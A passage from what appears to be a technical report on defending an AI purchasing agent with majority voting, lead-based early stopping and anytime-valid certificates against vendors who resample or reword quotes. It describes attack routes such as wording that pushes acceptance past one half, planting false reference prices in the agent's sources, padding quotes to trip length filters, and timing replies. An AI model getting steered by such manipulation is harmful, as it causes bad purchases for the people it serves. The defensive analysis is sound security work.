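Ding found similar overlap between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong answer as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong (67%, compared with 31% expected by chance), and the same wrong answer as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 (71%, compared with 38%). It matched Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which was not a statistically significant excess over chance.

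For an accept-or-reject decision, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant question is therefore how often they are wrong about the same quote, and several studies suggest that this overlap can be large:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
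- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that the verdicts of five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reaches the estimate in its title for a panel drawn from seven model families.

The last two estimates rely on Kish's approach, so they are only a rough guide to how well a majority vote would protect the purchasing agent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) directly calculates the lowest error rate a majority vote can reach, using correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, an unlimited committee would still be wrong on roughly 4% to 18% of decisions, which is 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate.

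A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Before adding a model to the panel, a company should therefore test whether the new model rejects the bad quotes that the current agent tends to accept.

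## What if the exploitable answer is the most common one?

Voting protects the purchasing agent because most of its samples reject the overpriced quote. If most of them accepted it, voting would make acceptance more likely. When each sample accepts the quote with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote of eleven samples accepts it 75% of the time.

### The same formula above one half

The binomial formula treats the two answers alike, so votes strengthen whichever answer has more than half of the probability.

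| Votes (n) | q at p = 0.55 | q at p = 0.6 | q at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 57% | 65% | 78% |
| 11 | 63% | 75% | 92% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% | over 99.99% |

When the exploitable answer is the more likely one, Aksu shows that the chance of the other answer still winning is at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²), where n is the number of votes and p is the probability that a vote goes to the more likely answer. For 101 votes at p = 0.6, this bound is 13%, while the exact chance is 2%.

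When p is above one half, the cause is usually a systematic error. For example, the agent's instructions may contain a market price that is far too high, so most samples judge the quote to be fair. Unlike the shared shocks of the previous section, this error is present in every run. Voting removes the random differences between samples but doesn't correct the mistake that most of them make.

The exploiter no longer needs to resample. Even without voting, a vendor facing p = 0.6 succeeds within five attempts 99% of the time, so voting helps a persistent vendor little. It helps vendors who ask only once much more, and they may not be trying to exploit the agent. Of 100 one-time quotes at p = 0.6, the agent would accept about 60 with single samples, 75 with eleven votes and 98 with 101.

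### How often voting lowers accuracy

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna measured this effect on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. Bahuguna then compared the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a 64-sample vote.

Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. On the worst question, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy by 47 percentage points. Before analyzing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least 33% of them, and the share was above 33% for both models.

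These rates probably overstate the danger for purchasing decisions. Llama's accuracy on one sample was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and a wrong answer matters here only if it benefits an outsider. If a vendor profited from one of the three wrong options on each question, chosen at random, only about a third of the affected questions would be exploitable, or 19% of all questions for Qwen. But misleading quotes, like GPQA questions, are written to make a wrong answer look plausible.

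### What reasoning changes

Many newer models reason at length before they answer. To isolate the effect of this reasoning, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. The full study contains 74,944 samples, from eight model settings that each answered 1,171 questions eight times. Four of those settings are the two Qwen3 sizes with reasoning on and off.

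Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers, drawn independently for the same question, are identical. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks and two model sizes), by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 65% to 77%. Because reasoning also reduces errors, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

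Reasoning also left fewer questions on which voting was likely to fail. The share of questions where fewer than half of the samples were correct fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly offset each other. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors whether or not the models reasoned.

An accept-or-reject decision has only one possible wrong answer, so only the smaller number of risky questions matters. If Althoubi's results carry over to purchasing, reasoning should leave fewer decisions with p above one half. When the exploitable choice has several forms, such as orders of different sizes, the concentration of errors also matters, because reasoning may scatter the bad votes less and make them harder to outvote.

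### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

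Voting cannot correct an error when the exploitable answer is the most common one. If an answer appears in 15 of 15 samples, its probability is at least 0.82 with 95% confidence, since 0.82^15 is about 0.05. Even at 0.82, a majority vote over 11 samples returns that answer more than 99% of the time.

More capable models also make stable errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions and altered versions of each, such as ones with different wording or reordered options. The models were wrong in only 8.7% of cases, but 60% of those errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 77.7% of these highly consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Each case has only four answers, so some of these errors might vary with more samples.

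Consistent answers were still more likely to be correct overall. The reported counts imply an error rate of 5.8% among highly consistent answers and 34% among the rest. Highly consistent answers are therefore usually right, but voting will not fix many of the remaining errors.

### Stable preferences in purchasing

The studies above count wrong answers, most of which would benefit nobody. Experiments with shopping agents resemble exploitation more closely, because each choice benefits someone.

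Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks, each presented in two orders. At temperature zero, five models chose the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality. Any website that controlled the order of the list could therefore control their bookings. At temperature 0.7, four of the five still chose the first hotel 89% to 99% of the time. If the 89% rate applied to every pair of hotels, a majority vote over eleven samples would choose the first hotel 99.95% of the time.

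The fifth model, Qwen3 0.6B, chose the first hotel 98.5% of the time at temperature zero but only 52% of the time at temperature 0.7. Voting would tend to restore the stronger bias. The models replied with a single letter, and temperature does not change which letter is most likely, so a large enough vote gives the same answer as temperature zero. All five models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The other 23 followed the order of the list less rigidly.

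Stronger models can have a similar weakness when offers arrive one at a time. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, buying agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions, never waiting to compare offers. A fast vendor has little reason to lower its price for such a buyer, though it isn't necessarily overcharging. Voting on whether to accept the first offer would make agents accept it even more consistently.

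### When acceptable answers split the vote

An exploitable answer can also win without a majority. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the overpriced quote in 30% of its samples, rejects it in 25%, asks for a discount in 25% and refers the quote to a manager in 20%. The agent avoids the bad purchase in 70% of samples, but "accept" is still the most common answer. "Accept" wins the vote 30% of the time with one sample, roughly 60% with 101 and about 97% with 1,001.

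The two-stage vote described earlier avoids this because it first settles whether to accept at all. Each vote then has a 30% chance of favoring acceptance and a 70% chance of opposing it, so acceptance wins 7.8% of the time with eleven votes and about 0.001% of the time with 101.

However, sorting the answers this way can backfire when the exploitable answers are split. Suppose the agent rejects the quote in 45% of its samples, orders 100 units in 20%, 200 units in 20% and 500 units in 15%. A vote on the exact action favors rejection, but a first vote on whether to buy favors buying, because 55% of the samples place an order. Requiring more than a simple majority to buy, a rule covered later, could prevent this.

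The sampling method can also change which answer is most common. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied Power Sampling, which makes likely chains of reasoning even more likely by raising the probability of each complete chain to a power (four in their tests) and rescaling the results. It lowered self-consistency scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points.

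An answer may win the vote because several different chains lead to it, and a change in sampling can reverse that result. Suppose one accepting chain has a probability of 40% and three rejecting chains have 20% each, so rejection has 60%. If the new sampling method squares each chain's probability, acceptance has 0.16 and rejection has 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. After rescaling, acceptance has 57% and wins the vote. A company that changes how its agent samples should therefore measure p again.

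### Wording that moves p past one half

Voting gives the vendor a reason to look for better wording instead of repeating the same request. Suppose a new sales pitch raises p from 0.47 to 0.53. The vendor's chance of success rises from 47% to 53% if the agent takes a single sample, from 27% to 73% with 101 votes, and from 3% to 97% with 1,001 votes. When p is near one half, taking n votes multiplies the effect of a small change in p by about √(2n/π), which is 8 for 101 votes.

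The same six-point increase in p raises q much less when p starts far below one half. With eleven votes, raising p from 0.10 to 0.16 increases q from 0.03% to only 0.4%. But a wording that raises p well above one half works almost every time, and once the vendor finds one, it can reuse it with other companies that run the same agent.

Sellers can influence shopping agents with modest changes to product descriptions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), an AI seller revised a product's description once, using data on competing products. The revision significantly increased the product's share of purchases in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. The agents chose among eight products, so a product could win a vote with fewer than half of the samples if it had more than any other product.

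Stable answers can also depend heavily on the wording of the agent's instructions. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked three models to select genes from a fixed table of statistics, repeating each prompt ten times. Two of the prompts differed mainly in whether they emphasized statistical significance or the size of the effect. Gemini 3's selections were highly stable across runs but barely overlapped between the two prompts, with an overlap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in emphasis may justify part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same selection under both prompts.

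A vendor might also alter the evidence the agent reads. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a test of financial research agents, accuracy fell to zero when the source passages contained wrong figures, but agreement among five samples stayed at 0.59. The samples agreed because they read the same wrong number. A vendor who can plant a false reference price where the agent looks for one could likewise lead the samples to agree on a wrong answer in every run.

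### When randomness is useful

In some situations an agent should be unpredictable, and voting makes it more predictable. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match, and loses a dollar if they differ. Neither player can be exploited if both choose each side half the time.

Suppose the agent wins when the coins differ and plays heads in 55% of its samples. An opponent who knows this can always play heads and win an average of 10 cents per round (0.55 − 0.45). If the agent takes a majority vote over 101 samples, it plays heads about 84% of the time, and the opponent's average gain rises to 69 cents. With more samples per vote, the agent would play heads almost every time.

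A purchasing agent faces a similar problem when it selects invoices for inspection. Inspecting an invoice protects the company, but it may be the minority answer. If the agent chooses to inspect a dishonest vendor's invoice in 20% of its samples, deciding from one sample gives a 20% chance of inspection. A majority vote over eleven samples lowers that chance to 1.2%.

The agent can keep the randomness by voting on the inspection rate and then using a random number generator to select the invoices. The draw must stay fixed for each invoice, because otherwise a vendor could withdraw and resubmit an invoice until it escaped inspection.

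### Is a stable error easier to fix?

One argument for voting is that it makes systematic errors easier for the agent's owner to find. At p = 0.6 with 101 votes, the agent accepts the bad quote 98% of the time, so a single test will usually reveal the error. But 50 tests can easily miss an error that appears in only 1% of samples, as shown earlier. The owner can also reproduce a stable error, correct it with a better price list or a spending limit, and rerun the test to check the correction.

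This works only if the owner tests the right quote and knows the right answer. A vendor can try many quotes and see immediately which ones succeed, while the company may see only an ordinary purchase.

The level of agreement among the agent's samples doesn't reliably show when the most common answer is wrong. In Bahuguna's study, when at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote.

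Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for differences in meaning between samples. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on Llama's internal activity, and adding signals from another model raised its score on these errors from 0.79 to 0.87. They also found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the newer models in the financial study had more errors in common. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 highly consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova would expect if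 the models failed independently.

An independent source of facts is more useful if the company has one. In one of Riasat's tasks, each of the three models repeated its own selection in all ten runs. A standard statistical calculation showed that Gemini's selection was correct, GPT-5.2's mostly differed from the reference and Claude's shared nothing with it. In *FinVeriQA*, checking answers against the same corrupted evidence left 65% wrong and unflagged, compared with 23% when checking against independent sources.

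The argument is therefore strongest for decisions such as comparing a quote with a reliable market price. It is weaker when the company has little outside evidence, as with an invoice for work that nobody can verify. Corrections can also become outdated. Allouah and colleagues found that after an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the top row of a page instead of the bottom row. A company would need to repeat its tests after each model update.

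## Can the agent stop voting early without reopening the gap?

When an agent draws eleven votes on every quote, most of them only confirm the result of the first few. The agent can stop sooner without helping a resampler, but only if it requires strong evidence before accepting. Many published stopping rules require less, because their designers wanted to save computation while keeping the same average accuracy.

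In a vote of eleven, the agent can stop at the sixth rejection, because the remaining votes can't change the result. At p = 0.1, this takes 6/0.9 ≈ 6.7 votes on average, and the voted probability q stays at 0.03%.

### Waiting for a lead

The agent can save more by stopping as soon as one answer has a *lead* of d votes over the other. With d = 3, three straight rejections end the run. After two rejections and one acceptance, "reject" is ahead by only one, so the agent keeps voting.

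Mathematicians know this as the gambler's-ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin per round until one of them has lost all d of their coins. The chance that "accept" wins follows from pairing each sequence of votes with its mirror image:

1. Suppose a run ends in acceptance and contains j rejections. It then contains j + d acceptances, so this exact sequence has probability p^(j+d) (1−p)^j.
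2. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends in rejection, with probability p^j (1−p)^(j+d).
3. The first probability is (p/(1−p))^d times the second, whatever j is. Every accepting sequence has such a partner, so q/(1−q) = (p/(1−p))^d.
4. Solving for q gives

q = 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^d).

For p = 0.1 and d = 3, this is 1/(1 + 9³) = 1/730, or 0.0014.

The expected number of votes comes from tracking how far "reject" is ahead. Each vote changes that number by 1 − 2p on average. When the run ends, "reject" is ahead by d with probability 1 − q and behind by d with probability q, which averages d(1 − 2q). The average final lead equals the average number of votes times the average change per vote (a result called Wald's identity), so the expected number of votes is

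d(1 − 2q)/(1 − 2p).

In the example this is 3 × 0.9973/0.8, or 3.7 votes. A fixed vote needs between seven and nine votes to do as well, since q is 0.27% with seven and 0.09% with nine.

| Lead (d) | q at p = 0.1 | Average votes | Fixed vote at least as safe | q at p = 0.4 | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 5 | 31% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 3.7 | 9 | 23% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 5.0 | 13 | 16% | 13 |
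| 6 | 0.0002% | 7.5 | 21 | 8.1% | 25 |

Since q is always smaller than (p/(1−p))^d, the company can keep a vendor's chance of success over k attempts below δ by choosing

d ≥ ln(k/δ)/ln((1−p)/p).

For 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.01, a lead of 6 votes is enough at p = 0.1. The agent then draws 7.5 votes on average, compared with 19 in a fixed vote. At p = 0.4, it needs a lead of 29 and draws 145 votes on average, compared with about 445 in a fixed vote.

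Early stopping can give the vendor a new clue, however, because an agent that draws its votes one after another replies more slowly when the votes are close. A vendor with many products could time the replies and resubmit the quotes that took longest. The company can prevent this by sending every reply the same amount of time after the quote arrives.

### What happens at a near-tie

The lead rule does not resolve near-ties. At p = 0.5, the formula gives q = 1/2 whatever lead d is required. The formula above for the number of votes becomes 0/0, so that number needs a separate calculation. The next vote changes a lead of s to s + 1 or s − 1 with equal probability, and the average of the two squares is s² + 1. The expected square of the lead therefore grows by one with every vote. It equals d² when the run ends, so the run takes d² votes on average. With a required lead of 6, the agent draws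 36 votes on average and still accepts half the time.

Even so, across a population of decisions, the rule gives a lower average q than a fixed vote with the same average number of votes. With p = 1/2 − t as before, ((1−p)/p)^d is about e^(4td) near one half, so q is about 1/(1 + e^(4td)). The area under that curve for t ≥ 0 is ln 2/(4d). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, its density is 2, so the average q is about 0.35/d. With a lead of 10, this is about 3.4%, and the rule takes an average of 31 votes per decision. A fixed vote of 31 leaves an average q of about 7%, and reaching 3.4% with a fixed vote would take about 135 votes.

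The average error therefore falls almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the average number of votes, instead of 1/√n. A vendor who keeps trying new quotes still needs only about 29 attempts on average against a lead of 10.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of the lead rule. It applies a system called MAKER to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it.

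MAKER makes a new language model call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system samples responses until one leads every other by three votes, then passes the winning position to the next call. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, MAKER made all the moves correctly.

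Getting every move right is mathematically the same problem as rejecting the quote in every attempt. Meyerson and colleagues find that the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. If one response in 100 is wrong and the whole task should succeed 90% of the time, their formula gives a lead of 2 for a thousand moves, 4 for a million and 5 for a billion.

A lead of 3 was enough for MAKER because single responses of normal length had error rates on the order of one in 1,000. At p = 0.001, a lead of 3 gives q of about one in a billion, so the expected number of wrong moves in the whole puzzle is about 0.001. The purchasing agent, at p = 0.1, would need a lead of 9 to keep the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds below 1%.

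MAKER also discards some responses before they count as votes. It rejects any response that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens, and draws a replacement. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. They were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they contributed to errors that clustered on particular steps. If all steps had been equally difficult, the first two votes should have both been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the system kept long responses and repaired malformed ones, and on fewer when it discarded both kinds.

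Under attack, the same filter could make a wrong acceptance more likely. Suppose a vendor attaches pages of terms to its quote, and the agent needs a long chain of reasoning to find the reason to reject it. If the length limit removes half of the rejecting chains and none of the accepting ones, acceptances rise from 10% of the votes to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 18%. With a lead of 3, q rises from 0.14% to 1.1%. If the limit removes more than eight in nine rejecting chains, "accept" becomes the most common answer. A company should therefore compare how often its filter discards accepting and rejecting chains.

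The puzzle also suits this method in other ways. Each move has one correct answer, which the researchers could calculate in advance, so they could estimate p from a random sample of steps before choosing the lead. The model received a complete strategy and only had to apply it. Small steps also make the votes more likely to agree. If one response contained ten moves and each was correct 90% of the time, only 35% of responses would be fully correct, and the rest would be wrong in many different ways. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per response.

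A company can break part of a purchasing decision into similar steps, such as reading the unit price or comparing it with a price list. Judging whether a claimed shortage is real is harder to divide, and nobody may know the right answer in advance. The puzzle's steps also come in a fixed order that no opponent chooses. A few steps had much higher error rates than the others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of sampling to settle. In a purchasing decision, the vendor can search for such cases.

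### Equal accuracy can hide a larger tail

Most work on early stopping tries to reduce the computation that self-consistency needs. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) tested the first widely used method, Adaptive-Consistency, on 17 datasets with three models of the time. After each sample, the method estimates the probability that the model really is more likely to give the leading answer than the runner-up, and it stops when this probability exceeds 95%. Compared with a fixed vote, usually of 40 samples, it reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average and up to 7.9, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%.

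The estimate initially assumes that every split between the two answers is equally likely. After v identical votes, the probability that the leading answer is the majority answer overall is 1 − (1/2)^(v+1). This is 93.75% after three votes and 96.9% after four, so the method can stop after four.

Any rule that lets the agent stop early sets a minimum for q, no matter how many votes the agent would draw in other runs. Suppose the agent stops if its first three votes agree. All three are acceptances with probability p³, and the run then ends in acceptance, so q is at least p³. At p = 0.1, this minimum is one in 1,000. Requiring four agreeing votes lowers it to one in 10,000.

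For the purchasing agent's quote, stopping early barely changes accuracy but greatly weakens the protection against resampling. Adding up the ways "accept" can win under Adaptive-Consistency at p = 0.1 gives q = 0.0104%, nearly all of it from runs that open with four acceptances. A fixed vote of 40 gives a q of about one in 10 billion. Switching from the fixed vote to Adaptive-Consistency therefore lowers the agent's accuracy on this quote by about 0.01 percentage points, well within the loss that Aggarwal and colleagues report, but it reduces the vendor's expected number of attempts from about 10 billion to 9,600. That is still a good result for a method that draws only about 5.6 votes on average here.

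*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReASC, a later method that can stop even sooner, after a single sample. ReASC measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities were in the least confident parts of the response, and accepts the answer if this confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it draws more samples, gives confident ones extra weight and applies the 95% rule to the weighted votes.

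The table shows their results for Gemma-3-27B on GSM8K, where no method could draw more than 16 samples. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, another method in the comparison, stops when all four samples in a batch agree. The last column is a calculation for the purchasing agent.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation saved | Earliest stop | q at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote of 16 | 97.04% | – | – | 0.003% |
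| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 97.04% | 71.4% | 4 agreeing votes | at least 0.01% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 97.04% | 71.4% | 4 agreeing votes | at least 0.01% |
| ReASC | 96.89% | 82.4% | 1 confident vote | at least 10% × g |

Here g is the share of accepting samples that pass the confidence check. If one in ten passes, the vendor succeeds at least 1% of the time, whatever happens in the runs that continue. ReASC settled 61% of the GSM8K questions with one sample, and 98.6% of those answers were correct. Neither figure measures how often a wrong sample passes the check on one particular decision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse with a systematically overconfident model.

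*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a goal closer to the defender's, which is to maximize how often a limited vote gives the same answer as an unlimited one. When all the questions are available in advance, it chooses after each sample which question should receive the next. When they arrive one at a time, it draws four samples for each question, estimates the difficulty from their pattern of agreement, and then sets the number of votes. On GPQA, it matched the full vote on every question with up to 75% fewer samples than giving every question the same number when the questions were available in advance, and up to 55% fewer when they arrived in sequence.

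However, PETS adds up this agreement over all questions, so a small risk on one decision has little effect on the total. It also measures only how strongly the first four samples agree, not which answer they favor, so it would mark the question as easy whether all four accepted the overpriced quote or all four rejected it. The company would need to check how many further votes such a question receives.

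### Certificates for the modal answer

The lead rule is safe only if the company knows roughly how large p is. An *anytime-valid certificate* removes that requirement. It limits the chance of ever mistaking another answer for the modal one, even if the agent checks after every vote and can stop at any point.

The stopping rule is based on a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each vote, bets a share λ of her money at even odds that the vote will be "accept". An acceptance multiplies her money by 1 + λ, and a rejection multiplies it by 1 − λ. The agent certifies "accept" as the modal answer when the gambler reaches 1/ε dollars.

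Suppose "accept" is no more likely than "reject". The game is then fair at best, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds the dollar she started with. Let P be the probability that she ever reaches 1/ε dollars. If she stops when she reaches that amount, her expected money is at least P/ε, so P is at most ε. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so the agent can check after every sample.

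The purchasing agent should accept only after it has certified "accept". Its probability of accepting, q, is then at most ε on every decision where acceptance is not the most likely answer, including near-ties. At p = 0.49, a fixed vote of 101 samples accepts 42% of the time, while an agent using a certificate with ε = 0.01 accepts at most 1% of the time. The certificate gives no protection when p is above one half, because "accept" is then the most likely answer.

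This protection requires more votes. At an exact tie, u acceptances in a row have probability (1/2)^u, so a rule that keeps q below 0.00001 in every such case needs at least 17 agreeing votes before accepting, while Adaptive-Consistency can stop after four.

The average number of votes also rises. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, give the best long-run rate for identifying the modal answer from votes alone when its probability is unknown. With two options, it is

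ln(1/ε)/(ln 2 + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)).

The table uses this rate to compare the methods for 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.01, so q must be at most 0.00001. The certificate's figures are approximate because the rate is exact only as ε approaches zero.

| Method | What the company must know | Average votes, p = 0.1 | Average votes, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote | p | 19 | 445 |
| Lead rule | p | 7.5 | 145 |
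| Certificate | Nothing about p | about 31 | about 570 |

At p = 0.1, a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing p therefore takes about four times as many votes. The number grows without limit as p approaches one half, so in practice the agent needs a maximum number of votes and an answer to give if it reaches that maximum without a certificate. A later section discusses this case.

Published certificates differ mainly in how they handle many possible answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate runs one betting game between the leading answer and the runner-up, and another between the leader and all remaining answers combined. It stops when the wealth in both games reaches 1/ε. If it reaches its maximum number of samples first, it returns the current leader with a warning that it has abstained. An agent that ignored the warning and acted on the leader would lose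 the guarantee.

This certificate saved only a modest number of samples in tests on MATH-500. With a limit of 100 samples and ε = 0.1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 74.9 on average and the 1.5B version used 86.5, counting questions that reached the limit. Majority-vote accuracy barely changed.

CITE, the test by Ota and colleagues, can certify an answer that is more likely than any single rival, even if it is less likely than the others combined. To account for answers that have not yet appeared, CITE limits how likely any one of them can be, using the fact that an answer with probability u stays unseen through t votes with probability (1−u)^t. With ε = 0.05, the limit is about 35% after 12 votes. CITE stops when the target answer has beaten the runner-up in the betting game and the target's probability is reliably above the limit for unseen answers.

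In one simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the most common answer in 93% of trials with up to 512 samples. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of trials, even with up to 2,048 samples. CITE's advantage matters less to an agent that sorts its votes into "accept" and "do not accept", because only two answers are possible.

CITE's guarantee holds only if the agent fixes the target answer before the vote. An agent that waits to see which answer leads and then tests that one has several chances to be wrong. The purchasing agent can easily meet this condition because "accept" is always the answer it has to justify.

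Ota and colleagues also tested false certification, the error that matters most to a defender, by making the runner-up the target. At ε = 0.05, the highest rate for any method was 5.2% in one combination of model and dataset and at most 1.2% in the others. They consider the 5.2% consistent with chance variation around the 5% limit. Confirming a limit of 0.00001 by experiment would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so at that level the company has to rely on the proof.

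The proof assumes that the votes are independent draws from one distribution. If an outdated price list affects the whole run, "accept" may really be the modal answer in that run, and the agent will certify it. In the earlier example with a within-run correlation of 0.2, this happens in 2.3% of runs, and a stricter ε cannot bring q much below that.

An agent may be able to reach a certificate sooner by using the probabilities that the model assigns to each permitted answer at the end of a chain, before it draws one. Huang and colleagues' method bets on these probabilities instead of the drawn answers and keeps the same kind of guarantee. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions, it used 46% to 96% fewer chains than methods that use only the answers, with the largest savings on the closest decisions. The tests used small models of at most 8 billion parameters. The method requires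 access to the model's probabilities, and it has no advantage if the model gives all the probability to one answer at the end of every chain.

### Why each run needs an error level of δ/k

An anytime-valid guarantee holds at every moment within a single run. When the vendor resubmits the quote, the agent starts a new run and the gambler starts again with one dollar. A certificate at level ε therefore limits the vendor's chance of success in each attempt, but these chances add up over k attempts.

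As with a fixed vote, a level of δ/k per run is low enough. It is also almost the highest level that works. In the worst case, every run certifies "accept" with probability ε, and the vendor's chance of success reaches δ when

ε = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k) ≈ −ln(1 − δ)/k ≈ δ/k,

where the last step holds for small δ. For k = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the exact value is 0.00001005 and δ/k is 0.00001, so the simpler formula is almost exact. The 0.05 level that researchers commonly use would be far too weak. A vendor with a worst-case quote would need only 20 attempts on average.

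The stricter level is practical because the number of votes grows with ln(1/ε). Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.00001 makes the level 5,000 times stricter but takes only 3.8 times as many votes (11.5/3.0). Ota and colleagues prove that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable.

If the company cannot limit k, it can make the level stricter with each run, for example by using ε = δ/(i(i+1)) for the i-th run. Since 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), the levels add up to at most δ, however many runs there are. Even a vendor who retries without limit then has at most a δ chance of getting an "accept" on decisions where that is not the modal answer. The company does not have to recognize the vendor, but it must count every run the agent makes for anyone. By the thousandth run, the level is about one in 100 million, which takes about 60% more votes than a level of 0.00001.

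## What does voting cost, and when is it worth paying?

Eleven votes cost the company up to eleven times as much as one. Most vendors are honest, so the company spends most of that money on quotes that nobody is trying to exploit. Whether voting is worth the money depends on the cost of each vote, the share of vendors who resample, and the loss from one bad purchase.

### The price of eleven votes

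Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the purchasing agent reads 3,000 tokens of instructions, price lists and quote, then writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. One vote costs

3,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.012 + $0.040 = $0.052,

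and eleven votes cost $0.572.

All eleven votes use the same prompt, so the company can use *prompt caching* to avoid paying full price for it each time. The provider stores the processed prompt and reuses it for later requests. For Opus 5.5, storing it costs $5 per million tokens and each reuse costs $0.20 per million. Input therefore costs $0.015 for the first vote and $0.006 for the other ten combined. The run costs $0.461, which is 19% less than without caching. Caching cannot reduce the $0.44 for output, because the model must still generate separate reasoning for each vote.

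To get this saving, the agent should send one request, wait for the response to begin, and then send the other ten. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that a stored prompt becomes available only after the first response starts. The stored prompt lasts five minutes by default, and a change to the text prevents reuse of everything from that point on. An agent that shuffles the answer options for each vote, to keep votes from sharing an error, should put the options at the end of the prompt and cache only the part before them.

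Some OpenAI models could also share the input by returning several answers to one request. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *In non-stream mode, when choices have multiple returns*, the customer paid for the input once and for every answer in full. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that newer models reject this setting, so each vote on those models needs its own request.

The table applies Anthropic's prices to the same decision.

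| Model | One vote | Eleven votes | Eleven votes, prompt cached |
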